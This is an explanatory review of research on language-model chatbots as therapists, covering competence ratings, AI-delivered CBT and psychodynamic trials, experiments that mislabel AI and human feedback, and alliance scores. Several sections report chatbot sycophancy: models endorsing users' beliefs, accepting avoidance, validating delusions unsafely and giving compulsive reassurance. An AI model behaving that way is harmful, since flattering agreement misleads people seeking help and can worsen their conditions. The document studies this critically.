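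Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which runs from 0 to 66. A score of 40 is the usual threshold for competence. The chatbot reached it in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human practitioners in earlier studies that used the same scale. The human average is barely above the threshold, so many human sessions probably fell short too.

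How the chatbot compares with human therapists depends on which studies of therapists are used. It did worse by 0.30 standard deviations against all of them. Against the six studies the team rated high quality, the gap was 0.08 and not significant, and against five of medium quality the chatbot did better by 0.52. The overall shortfall must therefore come mostly from the remaining, weaker studies. All these comparisons are indirect, because the therapists saw different patients, often with more serious problems, and different people scored the sessions. The students who scored the chatbot also knew it was a machine, and they applied a scale designed for recordings to text.

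The total score also mixes different skills. *DMT-CBT* (2026), which describes an AI counselling system, separates the scale's general skills (understanding, interpersonal effectiveness and collaboration) from those specific to CBT (guided discovery, focus and strategy). Herbener's chatbot scored higher than human practitioners on the general skills, but it did not reliably find the key belief, lead people to their own discoveries or adapt its strategy to the person. In Ellen's case, it would probably have been kind and completed the steps, but it might have spent the half hour on the wrong thought.

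### Written replies, and other tasks

Replying to patients in guided internet CBT is the job in therapy closest to what a language model already does. For *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) wrote five messages from fictional patients with functional somatic disorder, a condition of persistent physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. Each message received one reply from an experienced therapist and one from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024. Fifty-four psychologists and doctors rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which came from the model.

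| | Model | Therapists |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| Helpfulness | 3.85 | 3.93 |
| Empathy | 4.31 | 4.08 |
| Professionalism | 4.25 | 4.11 |
| Adherence to the treatment programme | 4.13 | 4.13 |

Only the difference in empathy was statistically significant. The raters recognised 79% of the therapists' replies and 63% of the model's, when guessing would give about 50%. The therapists took a median of 18 minutes to write each reply.

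Thirty of the raters also left comments, which were less favourable to the model than the scores. They described its replies as polished but generic, sometimes too empathetic, and so unchallenging that the advice might encourage patients to keep avoiding things. They found the therapists' replies less tidy but more concrete and personal. Lamm and colleagues plausibly suggest that one question per quality was too crude to pick up these faults, or that raters mostly commented when they had a complaint. The study also used only ten replies, five from the model and five from therapists. The ratings measure the quality of those ten quite precisely, but they are a weaker guide to other replies by a model or a therapist, and adding more raters would not change that.

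Tan, Cervin and colleagues (2025), in *AI meets psychology*, tested more of a therapist's work. They gave seven models that were current in July 2024 three textbook cases (depression, social anxiety and burnout) and 12 tasks for each, including explaining the case, planning treatment and role-playing a first session. Five clinical psychologists rated the answers blind. The models did better on structured tasks, such as setting goals or deciding how long sessions should last. They did worse at combining the details of a case into one explanation and at carrying out the treatment, and no model was good at everything.

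Newer models show a similar gap. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 on ruptures, which are strains in the relationship between patient and helper. For example, a patient may complain that an exercise is pointless, or politely agree to it without believing in it. The researchers wrote 21 short conversations containing ruptures, and 22 mental health experts each worked through seven. The models matched the answer key on the type of rupture more often than the experts did. But the experts found the models' attempts at repair only moderately effective, mainly because the models started solving the problem too soon.

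Some of this difference comes from the test's design. The researchers built the conversations from the manual that defines the ruptures, so the conversations contained the textbook signs, but the experts also considered interpretations that the answer key left out. The researchers also told each model to pick one of ten repair strategies from the manual, which may be partly why the replies seemed scripted.

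Across these studies, models follow a technique's structure well but are less good at fitting it to a person. A better model would not close the whole gap, because fitting a technique to someone also takes information about them. Half an hour after meeting Ellen, neither a model nor a therapist can know that she has felt like a fraud since school. A therapist will probably find out by the fifth session, and a model could too if it asks and the product lets it remember earlier sessions.

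Developers also face a trade-off between keeping a chatbot to the treatment and letting it respond to the patient. When Kuhlmeier's team let their chatbot converse more freely, it strayed from the treatment. Making it go through the phases in a fixed order improved its adherence but made it somewhat less responsive to what the patient had just said.

### When agreement gets in the way

Accepting the nap and failing to challenge avoidance are both cases of a model agreeing when it shouldn't. AI researchers call the tendency to side with users sycophancy, and they attribute much of it to training. Developers adjust models to produce the answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer answers that affirm them. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that models trained this way fail to distinguish supporting a person from endorsing that person's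 beliefs.

Therapists have to acknowledge a client's feelings without endorsing the beliefs behind them. A therapist can acknowledge Ellen's fear by telling her that waiting until tomorrow must be hard. But if the therapist says her manager is being unfair, they accept the belief Ellen was supposed to examine, and every later step then assumes it is true.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) found this distinction between warmth and agreement in a much more dangerous setting. It tested six models in conversations with users who expressed delusions. In the open-source models, 73% to 81% of emotionally validating replies were also unsafe, compared with less than 5% in the two proprietary models. The paper attributes the harm to accepting the user's premise turn after turn, not to warmth or tone. Delusions are very different from a worry about work, but the contrast between the models suggests that a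 chatbot can be warm without agreeing to everything.

Sycophancy seems to be strongest where it is least wanted in therapy, when users are looking for validation of themselves. In an audit of Google's Gemini models, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found sycophancy in all seven types of request it tested, and the most severe cases were of this kind. Users can ask a model to challenge them, but *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that a model that challenges only on request, and then goes back to validating, has not really changed. Some of its participants recognised the flattery and still felt drawn to it. Relying on users to ask is also a problem because someone who is sure that a thought is true has no reason to ask for a challenge.

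Even accurate reassurance can interfere with exposure. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often ask others to confirm that nothing terrible has happened, and the relief lasts only until the next doubt. Zaboski and colleagues give the example of someone who asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle. The correct answer is "no", but a person in treatment for this fear is trying to learn that they can touch the handle and live with the doubt, which the answer removes.

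Relatives give this kind of reassurance too, but they get tired of it or agree with the therapist to stop. A model can answer at once, sound certain, address the exact fear and repeat the answer forty times. Zaboski and colleagues argue that these features make it an unusually potent source of reassurance. They present this as a hypothesis, since no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens what people learn from exposure. By their reasoning, a model that hedged its answers would do less damage. They propose an experiment that varies how certain the answer is while keeping its source the same.

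A chatbot that refuses all comfort can't be the solution. Zaboski and colleagues say that an environment that never answers would not be ideal either, and a frightened person asking about a new symptom may just need the facts. The helper has to recognise when a question has become a ritual, which is hard to do from one message and easier with a record of the previous thirty.

Excessive agreement also makes competence scores harder to trust, because raters give credit for warmth, understanding and collaboration, and an agreeable model can appear strong in all three. Herbener told Dolan that assessing chatbots properly may require new methods that account for sycophancy, because many clinicians consider the ability to challenge a patient's beliefs important for change.

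### Psychodynamic therapy against CBT

If specific techniques matter, the choice of therapy a model delivers should affect the results. In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) ran what they believe is the first trial to compare two AI-delivered therapies. They randomly assigned 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety disorder to four weeks of AI-delivered psychodynamic therapy, AI-delivered CBT or a waiting list, with 34 people in each group.

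Both treatments ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and participants could send up to 75 messages a day. The psychodynamic assistant helped them notice feelings that made them anxious, how they defended themselves against those feelings, and recurring patterns in their relationships. The CBT assistant taught cognitive restructuring, exposure and behavioural experiments. A "critic" program checked every reply against the treatment protocol before the user saw it. Participants didn't know which therapy they had.

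The main measure was the Social Phobia Inventory, which runs from 0 to 68.

| Average score | Before | After four weeks | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychodynamic therapy | 39.2 | 31.1 | 28.1 |
| AI CBT | 41.4 | 31.9 | 27.6 |
| Waiting list | 41.4 | 35.7 | 36.7 |

After adjusting for missing data, social anxiety fell by 9.6 points with psychodynamic therapy (*d* = 0.79), 8.8 with CBT (*d* = 0.72) and 6.6 on the waiting list (*d* = 0.54). The waiting group improved more than two-thirds as much as either treated group. People in the waiting group filled in a symptom questionnaire every week, and Hlynsson and colleagues suspect that this prompted them to notice and confront their avoidance. Furukawa's self-check group also improved more than people who only waited.

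At four weeks, neither treatment had a significant advantage over waiting. The psychodynamic group scored 5.3 points lower than the waiting list (*d* = 0.43, *p* = 0.20), and the CBT group scored 2.2 points lower (*d* = 0.18, *p* = 0.73). The 5.3-point difference overstates the effect of the psychodynamic treatment, because that group had started 2.3 points lower. Its scores fell by about 3 points more than the waiting list's, or 0.25 standard deviations.

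A month later the gaps had widened. The psychodynamic group now scored 7.9 points lower than the waiting list, a significant difference (*d* = 0.65). The CBT group scored 6.2 points lower, which was not significant (*d* = 0.51). But after adjusting for the different starting points, the CBT group's advantage was slightly larger than the psychodynamic group's, so these results don't show that only the psychodynamic version worked. By then only 20 people in the psychodynamic group and 23 in the CBT group were still answering, compared with 31 on the waiting list, and people who had found the treatment useless may have been the most likely to drop out.

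Of the 45 users who answered a questionnaire about unpleasant effects, 69% reported at least one that they blamed on the treatment, most often the return of unpleasant memories. That may be a normal part of therapies that ask people to face what they avoid. But the researchers did not monitor suicide risk during the four weeks, relying instead on having excluded people at high risk beforehand. People with ADHD or autism finished about 6.6 points worse than others, after adjustment for initial anxiety severity.

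The two therapies did not differ significantly, with a gap of 3.1 points at four weeks (*p* = 0.63) and 1.7 a month later (*p* = 0.88). This is consistent with the Dodo bird verdict, as is the human evidence for social anxiety. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which short-term psychodynamic therapy differed from other active treatments by 0.01 across nine comparisons and outperformed waiting lists by 0.97, so the human treatments had similar, large benefits. The AI treatments did not clearly do better than a weekly questionnaire at four weeks, so their similar results could also mean that neither had an effect.

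The trial was also far too small to show that the therapies are equal. Only 22 psychodynamic and 24 CBT users completed the four-week assessment, about as many per group as in the average component study. Groups that small can reveal only a very large difference. The reported figures imply a 95% interval for the difference from roughly 0.8 in favour of psychodynamic therapy to 0.3 in favour of CBT, so either therapy could be better by an amount that matters to patients.

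It is also impossible to check whether users received two different therapies. To protect privacy, the app encrypted conversations on users' phones, and the researchers kept no messages or usage records. The CBT assistant may have explored feelings while the psychodynamic one gave practical tips. Users' comments suggest the therapies did differ, since the CBT group praised concrete steps and the psychodynamic group praised insight into their own patterns. But nobody knows how many people in the CBT group ever did an exposure exercise. To detect a difference of 0.24 between the therapies, researchers would need about 280 people in each group, and enough of them would have to share their conversations for researchers to check which therapy they received.

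## Does it matter whether people think the helper is human?

A technique that a language model delivers well may still help less if people doubt that a machine can help them. In Wampold's contextual model, therapy works partly through the patient's expectations, and many people expect less from software than from a therapist. Two trials published in 2026 tested whether this matters by misleading some participants about who was helping them.

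### How an expectation could help

A therapist might tell the man who stopped driving after his panic attacks that panic is a false alarm, that avoiding the car keeps it going, and that a series of short drives should weaken it. If he believes this, he may feel better before he drives again. *Patients' Outcome Expectations Matter in Psychological Interventions for Patients with Diabetes* traces this idea to Jerome Frank, who thought that hope alone could bring rapid relief.

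A patient who expects therapy to help may also try harder. *Clinician Interventions and Participant Characteristics That Foster Adaptive Patient Expectations for Psychotherapy* (Constantino, Ametrano and Greenberg, 2012) describes a study of CBT for anxiety in which patients with higher expectations did more of their homework, and those who did more homework had larger early falls in anxiety. In other studies, patients with higher expectations formed better alliances with their therapists, and better alliances were associated with better outcomes.

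Wording alone can raise people's expectations of a treatment. In a 1983 experiment that Constantino and colleagues cite, people expected more from a treatment when the description called it new and scientifically tested, gave examples of successful cases and used technical terms. A language model could easily write such a description. The helper's manner matters too. In another experiment, anxious people with high expectations did well only if a warm, enthusiastic therapist explained the treatment, while those with low expectations did well only if the therapist was cooler. If that result holds up, a chatbot that is equally upbeat with everyone may put off sceptics.

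### Why the correlation doesn't settle it

People who expect more from therapy improve somewhat more. The correlation of 0.18 given earlier corresponds to about 3% of the variation in outcome. *Patient expectations for outcome with psychological intervention for psychosis* reports that the 0.18 figure is based on almost 13,000 patients. It also cites a second meta-analysis of credibility, which found a correlation with outcome of 0.15, close to the 0.12 given earlier.

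The link between expectations and outcomes doesn't seem to depend on meeting the therapist in person. In *Association between expectations and clinical outcomes in online v. face-to-face therapy*, Pontén, Jonsjö and colleagues (2023) analyzed data from 491 people in six trials that randomly assigned them to online or face-to-face therapy. They rescaled each trial's scores to run from 0 to 1. After adjustment for initial symptoms, people with the highest expectations finished treatment with symptoms 0.27 lower than people with the lowest. This gap differed by only 0.01 between the two formats, but the standard error was 0.08, so the true difference could be as large as 0.17. Also, every online treatment included a human therapist who wrote to the patient.

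Other factors could produce these correlations. Constantino and colleagues report that patients with more severe symptoms, or several disorders at once, tend to expect less improvement, and they may do worse whatever they expect. *Not Just Nonspecific Factors* points out that part of expectancy is a stable trait, related to general optimism. Some patients may also predict their outcomes accurately. Someone who recovered quickly from two earlier depressions has good reason to expect another quick recovery.

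Another problem is that people in three of Pontén's six trials rated their expectations two weeks or more into treatment, when some may already have felt better. Pontén and colleagues found that the timing made no difference, but six trials are too few to test this well.

Few experiments have deliberately changed expectations, and their results are mixed. Constantino's group gave seven depressed patients cognitive therapy with added strategies for raising expectations and seven others cognitive therapy alone. The patients who received the added strategies improved more at first, but this advantage had disappeared by the end of treatment. In *Can verbal suggestions strengthen the effects of a relaxation intervention?*, adding positive suggestions to a brief relaxation exercise had no detectable benefit.

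*When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* (Locher, Gaab and Blease, 2018) describes a more encouraging result. Two groups of healthy volunteers did the same online writing exercise. The researchers told one group that the exercise improves mood in the long run, and told the other only that mood affects how people perform in it. Only the first group had a lasting drop in negative feelings.

### A drug described as useless

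A drug trial in Uppsala provides much stronger evidence that expectations can change the course of social anxiety. *Revisiting the SSRI vs. placebo debate* (Furmark, Wahlstedt and Faria, 2025) describes how 46 patients took the same dose of the antidepressant escitalopram for nine weeks. The psychiatrist told one group the truth and told the other they were getting an "active placebo" with side effects like escitalopram's. *Expectancy effects on serotonin and dopamine transporters during SSRI treatment* reports that the second group was also told the placebo would not improve their symptoms.

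Half of the correctly informed patients improved by a clinically significant amount, compared with 14% of the misled ones. Average symptoms fell by 2.24 standard deviations in the informed group and 1.13 in the misled group, so Furmark and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement to expectations. Brain scans of 27 patients showed that the drug had blocked serotonin transporters equally in both groups, which means the misled patients hadn't stopped taking their pills.

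The study leaves some doubt about the effect of the false story. Patients rated their own symptoms, and some of those misled may have been disappointed to think they were getting a placebo, which could have made them worse. The researchers also didn't give anyone a real placebo described as escitalopram, so the study can't show how much belief achieves without the drug.

### Swapping the label on the feedback

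Gerhard Andersson and Per Carlbring worked on the escitalopram research and later used a similar deception in online therapy. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) randomly assigned 263 adults in Sweden to six groups. One group waited, while the other five worked through the same nine-module internet CBT programme over nine weeks. Four of those five also received written feedback on their homework about once a week.

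Human therapists (three psychologists and ten psychology students in their final term of clinical training) wrote the feedback for two of those four groups. An OpenAI model wrote it for the other two, and a licensed psychologist checked every message before sending it. The researchers told half of the people in each condition the truth about who wrote their feedback and told the other half the opposite. The therapists didn't know which patients thought they were software, so they couldn't adjust their writing to that belief.

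Before random assignment, 349 applicants rated the treatment lower on average when they imagined feedback from an AI than when they imagined it from a human. On a questionnaire about credibility and expectancy, the average was 30.0 for the AI and 35.0 for the human. About 74% rated the human higher, and 14% rated the AI higher. The advertisements had mentioned AI, so people who dislike the idea may never have applied, and the general public could well be more sceptical.

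At the end, participants guessed who had written their feedback, on a scale from 0 (certain it was an AI) to 100 (certain it was a human).

| Who wrote the feedback | What the researchers told people | People assigned | Average guess at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 45 | 58 |
| Human | AI | 43 | 30 |
| AI | Human | 44 | 35 |
| AI | AI | 44 | 22 |

The label shifted people's beliefs by 20 points on average, but it convinced few of them. Those who received AI feedback under a human label still leaned towards thinking it was AI. The consent form had given everyone reason to be suspicious by warning that the study might mislead them. People's guesses also depended on who had actually written the messages, so the messages themselves contained clues. Only about half of the participants answered the question about authorship, and they answered it after treatment, so how well the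 treatment went may have influenced whether they thought the author was human.

### What happened to their anxiety

The main outcome was the score on the Social Phobia Inventory, a 68-point questionnaire on which a lower score means less anxiety. Hlynsson's team also used it in their comparison of AI-delivered psychodynamic therapy and CBT. Scores averaged about 40 at the start, and the table shows the differences after nine weeks.

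| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any treatment against waiting | 13.6 lower | 18.0 lower to 9.3 lower | 1.23 |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 1.2 higher | 3.6 lower to 5.9 higher | 0.10 |
| "AI" label against "human" label | 0.7 lower | 5.5 lower to 4.1 higher | 0.07 |
| Feedback against no feedback | 1.0 higher | 4.7 lower to 6.6 higher | 0.09 |

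The programme clearly helped. Who wrote the feedback, how it was labelled and whether people received any made no detectable difference. Depression, general anxiety and unwanted effects were also similar with AI and human feedback.

The researchers set out to show that AI feedback is non-inferior to human feedback, meaning not worse by more than a fixed margin. They set the margin at 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 points, based on a standard deviation of 11.07 in scores before treatment. To show non-inferiority, the whole 95% interval for AI feedback's disadvantage had to lie below 3.32 points. It ran from −3.62 to 5.91, so the trial did not establish non-inferiority. AI feedback could be somewhat better than human feedback, or worse by more than half a standard deviation.

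AI feedback had little chance of passing this test. The interval extended about 4.8 points on either side of the estimate, so a difference of zero would have failed, and the AI groups would have had to beat the human groups by about 1.4 points to pass. ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), the trial's public registry entry, gives a planned size of 480 people, but recruitment stopped at 263. Dropout reduced the sample further, and only 96 of the 176 people in the feedback groups completed the final questionnaire. With the same dropout rate, the planned 480 would still have left an interval of about 3.5 points either way, slightly too wide for a difference of zero to pass.

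The missing answers also affect the estimate. Among people who completed the final questionnaire, the AI groups averaged 28.2 and the human groups 24.2. Adjusting for starting scores reduces that gap to 3.1 points, or *d* = 0.28. The smaller figure of 0.10 comes from a model that also uses the weekly scores of people who later dropped out. This is a sensible way to handle dropout, but it assumes that people's earlier scores are a good guide to the final scores they would have had. Hlynsson and colleagues also estimated a 79% chance that the two kinds of feedback differ by less than the margin, a 17% chance that AI is worse by more than that, and a 4% chance that it is better by more than that.

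### If the feedback did nothing

The comparison with unguided treatment matters because, if written feedback added nothing to the programme, AI feedback could match human feedback even though both were useless. Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge this. They had expected feedback to improve outcomes by 0.46, the advantage found for guidance in the 2024 social anxiety trial. Instead, people without feedback finished slightly less anxious than those with it. Only 20 of the 44 people in the unguided group gave final scores, so the result is uncertain, but the interval rules out a benefit of more than about 0.42.

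The margin has the same problem. In Karyotaki's data on depression, a human guide improved outcomes by about 0.15. With a margin of 0.30, a large enough trial in that population would find that sending no feedback was "non-inferior" to a human guide. The margin makes more sense if feedback improves outcomes by 0.46, but nothing in this trial suggests that it did. Readers also can't confirm from the registry that the researchers chose the margin in advance, because they registered the trial in April 2026, about seven months after recruitment began.

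The psychologist who checked the model's feedback never changed a message, so participants read exactly what the model wrote. The check therefore limits the findings on effectiveness less than it might seem to. It would have mattered, though, if the model had written something dangerous. It may also have reassured anyone who knew about it, so the trial can't show how people would respond to feedback that nobody reads first. Carlbring has received honoraria from OpenAI, whose models the trial used.

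One exploratory result suggests that the relationship matters. In the feedback groups, people who rated the alliance higher had slightly milder symptoms in the next phase of treatment, while symptoms didn't predict later alliance. But this analysis covered only 86 people and compared different people rather than changes within each person, so it has the same weaknesses as older alliance research. Hlynsson and colleagues say the result would not survive a correction for the number of tests.

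### How large an effect should the label have had?

A rough calculation shows that the contrast between people's doubts and their results isn't very surprising, though Hlynsson and colleagues call it the most striking pattern in the trial. They suggest that the barrier to AI-supported treatment may be people's expectations rather than its outcomes.

If the correlation of 0.18 between expectations and outcome is entirely causal, raising expectations by one standard deviation improves outcomes by 0.18 standard deviations. Expectations were 5.0 points higher for the human version of the treatment than for the AI version. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 10.3, so the gap was 0.48 standard deviations. A label that closed the whole gap should improve outcomes by 0.48 × 0.18, or 0.09 standard deviations, which is about one point on the Social Phobia Inventory.

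The trial's interval for the label's effect runs from 5.5 points in one direction to 4.1 in the other, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of one point. By the rule given earlier for component studies, detecting an effect of 0.09 takes about 2,000 people under each label, and this trial had 89 under the human label and 87 under the AI label. Few people believed the labels, which would make the effect smaller still. The null result is therefore what one would predict from the existing research on expectations, and it doesn't show that expectations are unimportant in online therapy.

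The trial rules out a large effect. Telling people that their feedback came from an AI is unlikely to have reduced their benefit by more than about 4 points, or 0.37 standard deviations. By comparison, the false story in the escitalopram study reduced the improvement by about 1.1 standard deviations.

The large difference between the two lies probably explains most of this. The Uppsala patients were told that their treatment would not work. The Stockholm participants were told only that an AI or a human would comment on their homework, and everyone in the feedback groups still had a credible programme that explained social anxiety and gave them a plan for overcoming it. If expectations helped them, those expectations could have come mainly from the programme. Hlynsson and colleagues similarly suggest that structured written feedback makes people notice the content more than its source.

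### Students posing as a chatbot

In a smaller trial in China, reported in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 90 young adults with mild to severe anxiety to a chatbot, a human counsellor or no treatment. The two treated groups had eight hours of text-based CBT over four weeks. Both groups believed they were talking to an AI, but ten trained undergraduates wrote the replies for the human-counsellor group. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old when the trial took place in 2024.

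| | Chatbot | Students posing as AI | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before (GAD-7, 0 to 21) | 8.0 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| Fall after four weeks | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Perceived benefit (15 to 75) | 54.0 | 63.7 | not measured |

In the main analysis, neither treatment did significantly better than no treatment. The students' clients improved most, but they had also started out more anxious, and the two treated groups finished within half a point of each other. The clearest difference was in perceived benefit, which the students' clients rated almost one standard deviation higher, even though both groups attributed the help to an AI. In interviews, the students' clients more often described emotional support and new insights.

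What the helper writes can therefore affect how people judge it even when they believe it is a machine. The size of that effect in Huang's trial is hard to interpret, because the students had learned to imitate an AI's style. Their clients complained about mechanical language at least as often as the chatbot's users did. They also complained about slow replies. Students who wrote naturally might have done even better, and a newer model would probably have done better than GPT-3.5.

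The trial has serious weaknesses. Huang's team selected the 90 participants from a larger project using criteria it had not registered in advance. The first version of the paper also left out the three people who quit, and without them the students' clients did significantly better than the untreated group. After Cordos, in *Review Reports*, criticised the lack of an analysis that included everyone, Huang's team added one and the advantage was no longer significant. Because the result depends on how those three people are counted, it is weak evidence in either direction. The averages imply that all three were in the students' group.

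Another paper under the same trial registration, *A Pilot Randomized Controlled Trial of AI-Delivered vs. Human-delivered iCBT for Depression*, found a similar pattern. The chatbot's users stopped improving after two weeks, while the students' clients kept improving. Since both papers come from one project, the second does not independently confirm the first.

### Does the benefit survive the truth?

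Researchers may mislead volunteers who have agreed to it, but a product can't honestly tell its users that software is a person. The practical question for AI support is therefore what people lose when they know the truth. The Stockholm trial tested this directly. Its published estimates imply that people who received AI feedback finished about 0.9 points less anxious when researchers told them it came from an AI than when researchers told them it came from a human. This comparison is the most useful in the trial for an honest product but among the least precise, with 44 people in each group and an interval of roughly 7 points either way.

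Early doubts may also fade as people use a treatment. *Associations between treatment credibility, patient expectancies, working alliance and symptom trajectory* compared internet CBT with face-to-face CBT for health anxiety. At week two, the internet group found the treatment less credible and rated the working alliance lower. By week eight, neither difference was significant. Those patients were getting used to an unfamiliar format but still had a human therapist, so AI users' doubts might not fade in the same way.

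Research on open-label placebos tests whether expectations can help people who know that their treatment has no active ingredient. The treatment is usually a sugar pill, and the clinician tells the patient so. Locher and colleagues cite trials in irritable bowel syndrome, chronic back pain and allergic rhinitis. If openly given placebos work, a placebo effect doesn't require deception. But Locher and colleagues describe these pills as coming with social and emotional cues from a clinician. Any benefit could therefore depend on having a person hand over the pill, which AI support lacks. Patients also know whether they got a pill, so those who didn't may report less improvement because they are disappointed.

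Pontén and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which participants communicated with a clinician only over the internet before a pain test. The exchange led them to expect pain relief, and the placebo effect was about as large as in face-to-face experiments. Written messages can evidently raise expectations enough to change what people feel. But the helper was a clinician, and the participants didn't know that the treatment was inert, so the experiment doesn't show whether a machine could produce the same effect or whether the effect would persist if they knew.

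An app can have a placebo effect too, if people improve because they expect it to help. Measuring that effect requires a sham app that seems equally convincing but leaves out the technique. The Japanese trial of AI feedback came fairly close for one component, since participants didn't know which version of the programme they had. The questionnaires and emails in Furukawa's trial are a weaker substitute for a sham app, because they could have helped through attention and self-monitoring as well as expectation.

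Knowing that a helper is an AI is also very different from knowing that a treatment is a placebo. The Uppsala patients lost their reason to expect improvement. Someone who learns that software wrote their feedback can still have a good reason to expect it, if there is evidence that the treatment works. According to the registry entry for the Stockholm trial, for instance, the same CBT programme produced large improvements in 15 earlier trials with more than 2,400 participants. Researchers could tell everyone that an AI writes the feedback, and also tell a random half about those earlier results. That would test, without deceiving anyone, how far explaining the evidence can raise expectations and whether people improve more as a result.

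## Can people form an alliance with a language model?

People in the Stockholm trial who received written feedback also rated their alliance with its author every week. Their ratings rose during treatment, and Hlynsson and colleagues found no detectable difference between AI and human authors, or between feedback labelled as AI-written and feedback labelled as human-written. Taken at face value, the ratings show that people got on as well with the model as with the therapists, but whether to read them that way depends on what people mean when they rate an alliance with software.

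### Goals, tasks and bond

Most of these studies use the short Working Alliance Inventory. Patients rate 12 statements from 1 to 5, four each on goals, tasks and bond, which are Bordin's three parts of the alliance. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026) replaced "therapist" with "Clare", the name of a chatbot for mental health support. *From Alliance to Nexus* (Brünahl, 2026) objects that small edits like this keep the concept of a human alliance, although each part of it works differently when the helper is software.

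The statement about goals, "We agree on what is important for me to work on", presupposes a helper who could have disagreed. Ellen, who fears she is a fraud, might tell a chatbot that she wants to get better at preparing for meetings. A therapist might suspect that her hours of preparation keep the fear going, and suggest a different goal. If the chatbot simply adopted her goal, she would give it the highest rating for agreement. Brünahl calls this goal mirroring. The objection is weaker for a chatbot whose developers have tied it to a treatment programme, because the programme commits it to some aims whatever the user wants. Human therapists sometimes accept poor goals too.

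The task part of the alliance carries over best to a language model. Some of the statements about tasks concern the work itself, such as whether it gives the patient new ways of looking at the problem, and a person could rate these for a workbook. But someone who agrees with that statement is already reporting a kind of progress, which may be one reason task ratings are associated with improvement. Brünahl objects that software adapts the task to please the user. The behavioural activation chatbot did something similar when it put an evening nap into a plan because the patient proposed it.

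The bond is the hardest part to interpret. "I believe Clare likes me" is a claim about Clare's attitude. One user may mean it literally, another may mean that Clare writes like a friendly person, and a third may just have enjoyed the conversation. All three might rate the item 4. Trust is easier to interpret, though it may have a different basis from trust in a therapist. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diaries, chat transcripts and interviews from 24 people who often used general chatbots for emotional support. Knowing that they controlled the conversation helped build their trust. Trusting a therapist often means giving up some control, as the man who stopped driving does when he agrees to try the ring road.

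### The scores so far

Dartmouth described Therabot's alliance ratings as similar to those patients report for in-person providers. The questions covered whether users felt their provider cared about them and could work toward a common goal, according to the Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025). *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* gives the average as about 3.6 out of 5 and calls it moderate.

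Other chatbots get similar alliance scores. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,205 users of Wysa, an older, mostly scripted chatbot. Wysa's maker employed some of the researchers. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, reports that average scores for chatbots in general closely match those for CBT with a human.

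| Chatbot | Overall alliance (1 to 5) | Bond (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot (language model) | about 3.6 | not given |
| Clare (language model) | 3.76 | not given |
| Wysa (mostly scripted) | 3.64 | 3.98 |
| Average in the review of reviews | 3.36 | 3.80 |

Clare's users gave these ratings only three to five days after they started, and Wysa's users gave theirs within five days of installing the app.

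Users also rate the bond higher than goals and tasks. Each part has four statements, so Wysa's figures imply an average of 3.47 for goals and tasks, and the review's imply about 3.1. The bond is the hardest part to interpret when the partner is software, and it was the weakest predictor of outcome in the pooled studies of internet treatment.

The claim that chatbots match therapists predates the use of language models in therapy. In 2021, staff at Woebot Health compared users' ratings of their bond with the company's scripted CBT chatbot to published figures for other forms of CBT. Their paper was titled *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021). If a scripted program could reach that level, either people bond very easily or a good score is easy to get.

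The same company later tested what a language model adds. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, randomly gave 160 American adults one of two versions of Woebot for two weeks in late 2023. Both versions had the same exercises, but in one a language model wrote the responses. The two groups gave similar bond ratings after three days and after two weeks, and reported similar satisfaction at the end. The November 2026 review of generative chatbots likewise found no advantage in alliance over other conversational programs.

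Campellone's participants may not have been able to tell the versions apart. 66% of those with the language model correctly identified their version, compared with 34% of those with the scripted one. If they had only two possible answers, about two-thirds of each group thought they had the language model. The trial was small and short, the company ran it, and the researchers reported averages without testing for differences. They also checked every message to and from the model, so nobody conversed with it freely. A newer model with more freedom might do better.

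Simply having a conversation may raise the alliance score. The review that reports Therabot's average also describes a trial in which users rated their alliance with a chatbot, XiaoE, significantly higher than the comparison group rated theirs with an e-book.

### Why equal scores may not mean equal alliances

People rate things against what they expected. The man who stopped driving might give his therapist a 4 because she remembered which junction frightened him most, and a chatbot a 4 because it was much smarter than he had expected. Scores for two kinds of helper are comparable only if people with equally good alliances give the same answers about both, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. Researchers who replace "therapist" with "Clare" and compare the scores assume that this condition holds. They can test part of it by checking whether the 12 answers correlate in the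 same way for both helpers, and whether one helper gets unexpectedly high scores on particular statements.

Campellone's trial gives a reason to doubt that people form an alliance with a language model. When users described a problem, the chatbot restated it and asked whether it had understood. Users answered yes 98% of the time with the language model and 69% with the scripted version. They nevertheless rated their bond with the two about equally, though a therapist who misunderstood nearly a third of what patients told her would probably lose some of their goodwill. Perhaps people forgive software for mistakes they would resent in a person, or perhaps the bond ratings mostly reflect how pleasant the app was.

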